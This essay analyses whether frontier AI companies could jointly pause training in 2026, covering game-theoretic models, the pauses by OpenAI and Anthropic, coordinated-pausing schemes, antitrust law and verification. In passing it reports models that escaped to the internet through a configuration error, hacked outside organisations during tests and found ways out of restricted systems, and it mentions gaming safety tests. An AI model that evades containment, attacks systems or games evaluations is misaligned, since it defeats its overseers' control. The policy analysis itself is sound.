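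Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says the companies are in a classic prisoner's dilemma, because any company that slows down alone risks losing to the others. But a company faces the same risk in an assurance game. Telling the two games apart would require observing what a company does after its rivals stop, and no company's rivals have all stopped for long enough to observe this.

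In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) doubted that coordinating a pause is as hard as people assume. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all warned that AI could endanger humanity. Grace asked what would prevent these four from agreeing to pause together and working out how to verify it. They would also need China's leader to agree, but she saw no reason to think that argument or incentives could not persuade him.

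Her argument is strongest if the four are in an assurance game, where they may only need to talk to each other. If one of them would rather train while the others pause, they would also need a way to punish cheating. Their money and political influence might help them set one up, though competition law could be an obstacle.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which either game can arise. The players are two states, a leader and a follower, rather than companies. Each state either races to build superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost all economically relevant work. A state that pauses can still win, but its chances are lower if the other state races.

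Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, a catastrophe occurs with probability 1 − s and costs each state C. Roussel and colleagues set s at 0.85, for a risk of 15%. If the winner paused, there is no risk. The uncertainty about the technology is σ. The larger σ is, the less a burst of speed improves a state's chances, and B = (1 − s)/σ measures that improvement.

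Let q be the chance that a state's rival wins when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, the state prefers to pause when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1.

If the rival races, the state prefers to pause when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1.

These cut-offs are levels of danger, but they can be converted to thresholds, which are numbers of participants. In the cases below, a state whose C is above the second cut-off has a threshold of 0, and one whose C is between the two cut-offs has a threshold of 1.

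Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1), σ is 0.2, and the leader has a 60% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. Then B is 0.75. For the follower, q is 0.6, so the first cut-off is 0.528 × 0.6/0.15 − 1, or 1.11. The follower will join a pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 1.11 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The table gives all four cut-offs and shows what happens if the leader's chance of winning is 80%.

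| Lowest cost of catastrophe, C, at which | Leader has a 60% chance | Leader has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| the leader pauses if the follower does | 0.41 | 0 |
| the leader pauses even if the follower races | 1.53 | 0.27 |
| the follower pauses if the leader does | 1.11 | 1.81 |
| the follower pauses even if the leader races | 2.80 | 4.06 |

In the 60% column, below 0.41, both states race whatever the other does, although both would do better if both paused, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.41 and 1.11, the leader would join a pause but the follower wouldn't, so both race. Between 1.11 and 1.53, they are in an assurance game. Above 1.53, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. Disagreement about which game the states are playing may therefore come from disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be.

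A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. If C is 1.2, the states are in an assurance game when the leader's chance is 60%, but at 80% the leader pauses and the follower races.

Roussel and colleagues argue that expert warnings, opinion polls and new government institutions show that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. This evidence doesn't show how close that cost is to any of these cut-offs, which depend on numbers nobody has measured. The researchers also assume that a pause removes all the risk, that the states choose only once, and that both see the same C. They expect more players to leave less room for a moratorium, which counts against applying the model to half a dozen companies. Their article is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause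 since 2023.

### Words and conditional offers

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, according to Roussel and colleagues. No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that the main developers could agree to limit how much the capability of the best models grew each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. It proposed no figure and did not say who would have to agree. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well, and that studying the dangers of AI on the models of that period would have been like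 studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good. Amodei agreed, saying "I would prefer that," according to The Business Times' *The lab leaders want to slow down on AI*. Hassabis also said a slowdown "would require some coordination", as quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026).

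Amodei thought the obstacle was China. He said it would be very hard to reach an enforceable agreement with adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace. He argued that if the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, the competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident we can work out" (Hindustan Times' *Safety vs speed* (2026)). In effect, he described an assurance game between two companies within something closer to a prisoner's dilemma between two countries.

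The next month, Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Under a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead. The old promise amounted to a threshold of 0 once an AI system was dangerous enough, and Anthropic now keeps that threshold only while it is well ahead. Similarly, the leader in the model is readier to pause alone when its lead is large.

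In June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai noted the proposal's strict limits. Under the proposal, the leading laboratories would slow or pause training together to gain time for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. In July, Hassabis proposed that companies share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch, and suggested that they could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light (Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*).

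These were conditional offers, but much looser than a conditional pledge. As reported, neither proposal specified how many signers were needed or the date on which they would stop.

### The pauses after Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July acted as a public signal, because every AI company learned what agents like the ones involved could do and knew that its rivals had learned it too. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training.

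In August, OpenAI announced that it had suspended some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had meanwhile found that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests. At the end of August, it said it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

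On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found several ways out, and OpenAI closed them and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also called off the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

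OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had stopped because OpenAI had, and that relied on public announcements, would have unknowingly continued its halt alone for three weeks.

### Nine hours in September

On 12 September, between OpenAI's August and September pauses, the leaders of four companies endorsed slower development. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. An hour later, Musk wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct, though the details needed work. Berkowitz called Musk's support a shock because Musk had stayed out of earlier calls from the industry,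 but Musk had signed the 2023 letter.

Amodei said he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and he wanted governments to seek an agreement with China.

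He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The four men endorsed slower work without saying how much slower.

The sequence looks like a cascade, because each man could see who had already spoken and each endorsement made the next less risky. By evening, Hassabis might have attracted more attention by staying silent than by agreeing. But only one firm commitment spread from one company to another. Amodei unilaterally committed to let in outside evaluators, and Altman promised to do the same.

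Amodei's offer to slow down also had a limit. If American companies slowed by more than their lead over Chinese ones, he wrote, the Chinese projects would pull ahead. A Chinese holdout would therefore limit how long a halt could last, even if every American company joined.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join the other four. Three days later he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Altman also thought companies could take some steps without an agreement. He welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

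President Trump rejected new guardrails within days and promised at the end of the month never to "stifle" AI. This was a serious obstacle to Amodei's plan, because he thought some forms of coordination between companies would need government support.

Berkowitz reported that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Amodei welcomed the agreement, but the channel doesn't commit anyone to train more slowly.

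### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's reply

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. The company planned to spend the six weeks on security and alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to this work and had already fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

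*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after training any model that "advances the frontier". During that time, the company won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead and 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead. But METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, it would still improve its models nearly 1.8 times as much in a year as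 it had the year before.

Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares, which had been publicly traded for 11 days, rose 15.9% that day. Other news may have affected the price, but a large loss of confidence would have been easy to see.

When he announced the delay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that he believed companies could build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they could not.

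Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, later that day. They proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence and said these limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each level of capability. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

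OpenAI decided to publish its models' perplexity over time to help create a shared measure of progress. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes perplexity as a measure of how well a model predicts text. If rivals published theirs too, each company could see roughly how fast the others were moving. That might reassure a company that fears falling behind, but a company that learns it is only slightly behind may be tempted to speed up. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about who is ahead makes a moratorium easier to sustain.

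### Did anyone halt because others had?

Each company gave reasons of its own for these decisions.

| When, in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Security after the Hugging Face incident |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments, for several weeks | Security and alignment |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A model had gained internet access |
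| November to at least January | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | A higher standard of safety |

August comes closest to a joint halt, since both companies held back some training within a few weeks of each other. But both had just discovered that their models had attacked outside organisations, so they may have been responding to similar events and not to each other. Anthropic's November decision came about two months after OpenAI resumed training, so there was no longer an OpenAI pause for Anthropic to join.

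The companies' stated reasons are not conclusive, because a company that had waited for a rival might not say so, particularly if its lawyers worried that an understanding between competitors was illegal. Still, there is no public evidence that any of these pauses depended on another.

For short pauses, then, OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to have had a threshold of 0, but either might not halt alone for a year. A company's threshold probably rises with the length of the halt, because it would lose part of its lead in a few weeks but could lose everything in a year. The same company might be willing to halt alone for six weeks, but to halt for twelve months only if all of its main rivals did too. None of the pauses lasted long enough to test this.

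No one had followed Anthropic by early December either. OpenAI's statement came within hours of Amodei's essay and announced no new pause. Two days is too short to judge, since a company may need weeks to decide on something so costly. But OpenAI's complaint about not knowing its rivals' standards suggests that it cares what others do when the stakes are larger.

Amodei believes that companies do follow one another, though less directly, through what he calls the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that after a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he gives no figures.

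The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that this method could give Anthropic's rivals a false idea of what recruits care about, if candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. This would be a mild case of preference falsification, though it would push companies towards caution. The method is also better suited to practices that a company can adopt with little sacrifice, since recruits are unlikely to persuade a rival to give up a year of training.

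### Commercial and political motives

Some critics think the companies had other reasons for wanting a slower pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf argued that Anthropic was winning the race, that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit it, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until after 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went ahead with its sale in November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record.

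A slower race helps the leader. But in the model of the two states, the leader is more willing to pause even though both fear a catastrophe equally, because it needs the extra speed less. Anthropic's position therefore doesn't show whether Amodei was protecting the company's lead or simply found it easier to be cautious because the company was ahead.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic on the night of 12 September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect them from competitors.

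The companies have since partly met his challenge. OpenAI stopped for 11 days and Anthropic for at least six weeks, though no law required either to. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The laws he proposes would let states impose stricter rules in most areas and would not protect companies that comply from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would have reason to ask for limits on state rules and protection from lawsuits. But expensive tests and audits could still burden small competitors more than they burden Anthropic.

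OpenAI responded to such suspicions by saying that shared standards would keep cautious companies from losing out to careless ones. Altman and Brockman said they wanted many companies to succeed rather than just one.

Politics may also explain the timing. Berkowitz pointed out that the September statements came 51 days before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban the most advanced AI. Endorsing a slower pace may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others. If so, the four leaders were responding to a common threat, and their agreement is weaker evidence that each was waiting for the others.

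Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic wasn't cautious enough. He argued that by staying at the front, Anthropic pushes other companies to build superintelligence faster as well as to copy its safety practices, which he thought badly inadequate. Amodei conceded that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can lead by example to some extent from second place, but he argued that the leader's example has more influence.

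What Anthropic does in January may help to distinguish between these explanations. It has already received most of the good publicity it can get from a delay, and it will lose more of its lead with each further week. A company that cared mainly about appearances would therefore start training on schedule, whatever the state of its safety work.

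## Proposed arrangements for a joint halt by AI companies

Each AI company that paused in 2026 decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. To stop together, companies would have to agree on what triggers the halt, who takes part, how members prove they have stopped and when they may resume. They would also need to know that their agreement was legal.

As Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did so too. A rival could not tell from this whether Anthropic's pause would also depend on DeepSeek in China. If companies named the developers that had to join, each could see who had not yet agreed and which holdouts the others would accept.

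### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed plan dates from 2023. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that a failed safety test should start the halt. The plan has five steps:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
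3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that started the pause.

The third step guards against a stalled cascade. When one of the seven developers with a gap in their thresholds halted, no others followed. Under this plan, all seven would stop when one model failed, without waiting to see how many others had stopped. If everyone knows that the notice went to all seven, the notice also creates common knowledge of the danger.

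Something still has to make the other developers stop. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the plan, from voluntary to legally required:

| Version | Who tests the models | Who tells the others | Who enforces the pause | Who decides on restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside organisations | Results are public | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
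| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett liked voluntary pausing least, because a single developer that ignored the pressure might cause severe harm. A contract is stronger, but a developer could choose to pay the penalty and keep training. They thought that developers should eventually face a legal requirement, but that the mutual auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable.

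An arrangement similar to a mutual auditor has already been tried. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But METR was only assessing risk, and had no power to make one company stop because another's model had failed.

### Deciding that a model has failed

In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Their plan leaves open the hard question of which capabilities are dangerous enough to justify a pause.

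Even people with access to confidential evidence can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If crossing such a threshold halted the whole industry, the companies would care a great deal about who decided whether it had been crossed.

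Letting each developer choose its own auditor would avoid giving one organisation so much power, and different tests might catch different dangers. If seven auditors each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a danger that all the models share, the chance that at least one spots it is over 99%. But if each also has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, and any alarm stops everyone, the chance of a needless halt is about 30%. The developers would also have to agree on what counts as equally dangerous across different tests. And because auditors would compete for clients, a developer could look for a lenient one.

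Alaga and Schuett feared that a developer might trigger a pause for competitive advantage, either to catch up if it was behind or to delay its rivals if it was ahead. A developer that wants to avoid a pause might train its models to pass the tests without making them safer. Secret test questions make this harder, but outsiders then have more trouble checking that a failure is genuine.

Restarting raises similar problems. The developers whose models passed will probably want to resume before the one whose model failed. If each decides for itself, the first to resume may draw the others back. Letting an auditor or regulator decide when they all restart would prevent this, provided the companies accept the decision. However, the companies could still improve their methods during the pause and then make a sudden leap once they can train large models again.

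### Why an agreement to stop may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification. A standard example is an agreement between rivals to limit output. Felstead argues that a joint pause could fall into this category, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

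Safety might not be a good defence even if a court did weigh benefits against harms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about a catastrophic danger to people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, damages of three times the harm, and lawsuits by state attorneys general even if the federal government does not sue.

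Felstead finds that the antitrust risk differs among Alaga and Schuett's versions of a pause. The risk is greatest with a formal contract between companies and small with voluntary pausing, because a company that acts alone has made no agreement. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that would make a pause hold are also evidence that the rivals have an agreement. A conditional pledge has the same weakness, because each signer's promise expressly depends on the others'.

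Other lawyers are less worried. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought the companies had chosen their words badly and could have talked about developing safety procedures together, with slower releases only as a consequence.

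That approach has its own danger if companies treat a shared standard as a maximum. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhaust technology, they agreed not to do better than the law required.

The public statements of 12 September have led to a lawsuit. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The subscribers argue that the companies agreed to slow down, which reduced the value of their subscriptions. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The case may fail, because US courts usually require more than similar behaviour to prove an agreement. But the replies that let each chief executive see where the others stood are now central to the case.

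### Routes to legal permission

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. Even with a favourable letter, private plaintiffs and states could still sue. Felstead suggests new federal guidance on when a court should weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning the pause outright. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have opened an inquiry into such guidance for competitors in general.

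The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of joint research, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that its protection is only partial. The law firm adds that companies would have to consider trade secrets, export controls and their duties to shareholders.

The US government could also lead a joint halt. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The disaster agency FEMA used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether the Act could cover a pause in AI training.

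Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution. If a law required every developer to stop at a given level of capability, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Rivals may generally lobby together for such a law, even if it would limit competition.

US officials have so far responded poorly to AI companies' calls for an antitrust exemption. Days after Amodei's September essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to the headline of Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

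Legal risk also affects what companies can say to one another. If an organiser asked each company how many rivals would have to stop before it did, the answers could show that a halt was possible, but a plaintiff could present them as the terms of an illegal deal. Amodei asked only for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to discuss it.

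Both may be right, since comparing test results is safer than comparing plans to stop. But companies that share only test results still won't know one another's thresholds. An auditor could collect the thresholds in confidence, but courts can treat rivals who coordinate through a go-between as having agreed with each other. A government official with clear legal authority could collect them with less risk.

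### Evaluators inside the companies

Each company in a halt also needs to know whether the others have stopped. Under the detection-lag condition, cheating becomes more attractive the longer it can go unnoticed. In September, Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that an employee has, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. The evaluators would check training processes as well as finished models.

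Anthropic began doing this on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly similar to those of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind was removed and whether it agrees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

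METR was then the only evaluator with this level of access. Others, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI has promised to admit embedded evaluators too. A company with embedded evaluators can prove that it has stopped, but it cannot be sure that its rivals have stopped until they all have embedded evaluators as well.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he pointed out that large banks get teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice. Six people might miss a flaw in one of many safety tests, but they would be more likely to notice a large training run, which occupies many chips and employees for weeks.

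Confidentiality is another problem. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate project with different rules, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing that evidence could have shown others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

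For a halt to work, rivals only have to learn whether a company is training, and an evaluator can report that without explaining how the training works. OpenAI resumed training in October and said nothing for three weeks. An evaluator with permission to inform OpenAI's rivals could have told them the same day.

### Monitoring computing clusters across borders

American and Chinese laboratories are unlikely to let evaluators from the other country work on site. The two governments could instead inspect the clusters of chips that large training runs need.

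Suppose inspectors check the records of randomly chosen chips, and a company is secretly using a share f of its chips for training. The chance that n checks all miss the secret run is

(1 − f)^n.

If the run uses 1% of the chips, 300 checks have about a 5% chance of missing it, whether the company has 100,000 chips or a million. Inspectors who repeated the checks every week would probably catch the company within a week or two.

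The calculation assumes that the records have not been falsified and that inspectors know about every cluster. Chips in an undeclared building never enter the sample. Sales records, electricity use and satellite images might reveal the building, but from outside, a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a model or running one for customers. Even the records may not distinguish the two, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model. Inspectors would need enough access to tell training from customer use, but not enough to copy the model.

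The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September is a much weaker measure than inspections. Amodei listed coordination with authoritarian governments as the last of his three steps and acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify.

### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a US law for companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator. The five new proposals would also apply before a company trains a model or uses it internally. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describe all five. The table compares them with Anthropic's voluntary steps and lists the failure each legal requirement would address.

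| Proposed legal requirement | Anthropic's voluntary step | Failure the law would address |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports | Missing common knowledge |
| Testing by the government or licensed organisations, with government power to block training or release | Works with several outside evaluators | A holdout within the United States |
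| Embedded evaluators at every frontier company | Has admitted six METR employees | Slow detection |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve future ones | Waits 14 days | A stalled cascade, since nobody has to wait alone |
| Limits on capability that rise only with better safety and security | Has delayed training its next model | A stalled cascade, and a holdout within the United States |

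The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would bind every frontier company, and a government agency could extend it considerably. The 14-day wait is an experiment that binds only Anthropic, which can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if AI passed beyond human control after six more generations of models, six 14-day waits would delay this by only 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the legal wait would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Both figures are probably too high, because companies could keep improving their methods with older models while they waited.

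Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its rivals do. He reads Anthropic as willing to accept a 60-day wait only if its competitors must accept it too. On that reading, Anthropic's threshold would be 0 for a 14-day wait and much higher for a 60-day wait.

To limit capability, Amodei would rather have an agency block models that lack adequate safeguards than cap the computing power companies may use. He suggested the AI safety body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. The law would still have to define which companies it covers. A critic quoted by Hot Air says that sample legislation from Anthropic would cover models trained with 10^25 calculations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. A low threshold makes it harder for holdouts to avoid the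 rules, but it makes smaller companies pay to comply with rules meant for the largest.

### The case against

Some opponents think a joint halt would give a few companies too much power. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Companies that already have the best models could use a shared limit to keep others from catching up. A law made in public reduces this danger, but it gives the government power to block a company's training. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, companies have reason to fear that officials might use that power to punish them. Amodei's outline would require a defined administrative process before the government could block a model.

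The evaluators may also be too close to the companies. Hot Air, a conservative website, argues that outside auditors share funders and personal ties with Anthropic even when they are legally separate. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess. Such a rule can't prevent friendships or a shared outlook. Government examiners would be more independent, but few people outside the industry have the necessary expertise.

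Others think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A permanent ban would still need a definition of what it forbids and a way to detect violations, though not a rule for restarting.

Holdouts abroad are harder to deal with because a US law would not bind Chinese developers. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought the fear of China catching up was overblown. They expected pauses to be short, US export controls to limit China's supply of advanced chips, and Chinese companies to hesitate to build frontier models for fear of their government.

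The last of these reasons is now much weaker. Chinese laboratories released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and one published in November scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to Hot Air. A single index is weak evidence of how far behind they are, but the gap is clearly small enough that a long American halt would risk losing the lead. Many of these models are also open-weight, so nobody could restrict access to them if later tests showed they were dangerous.
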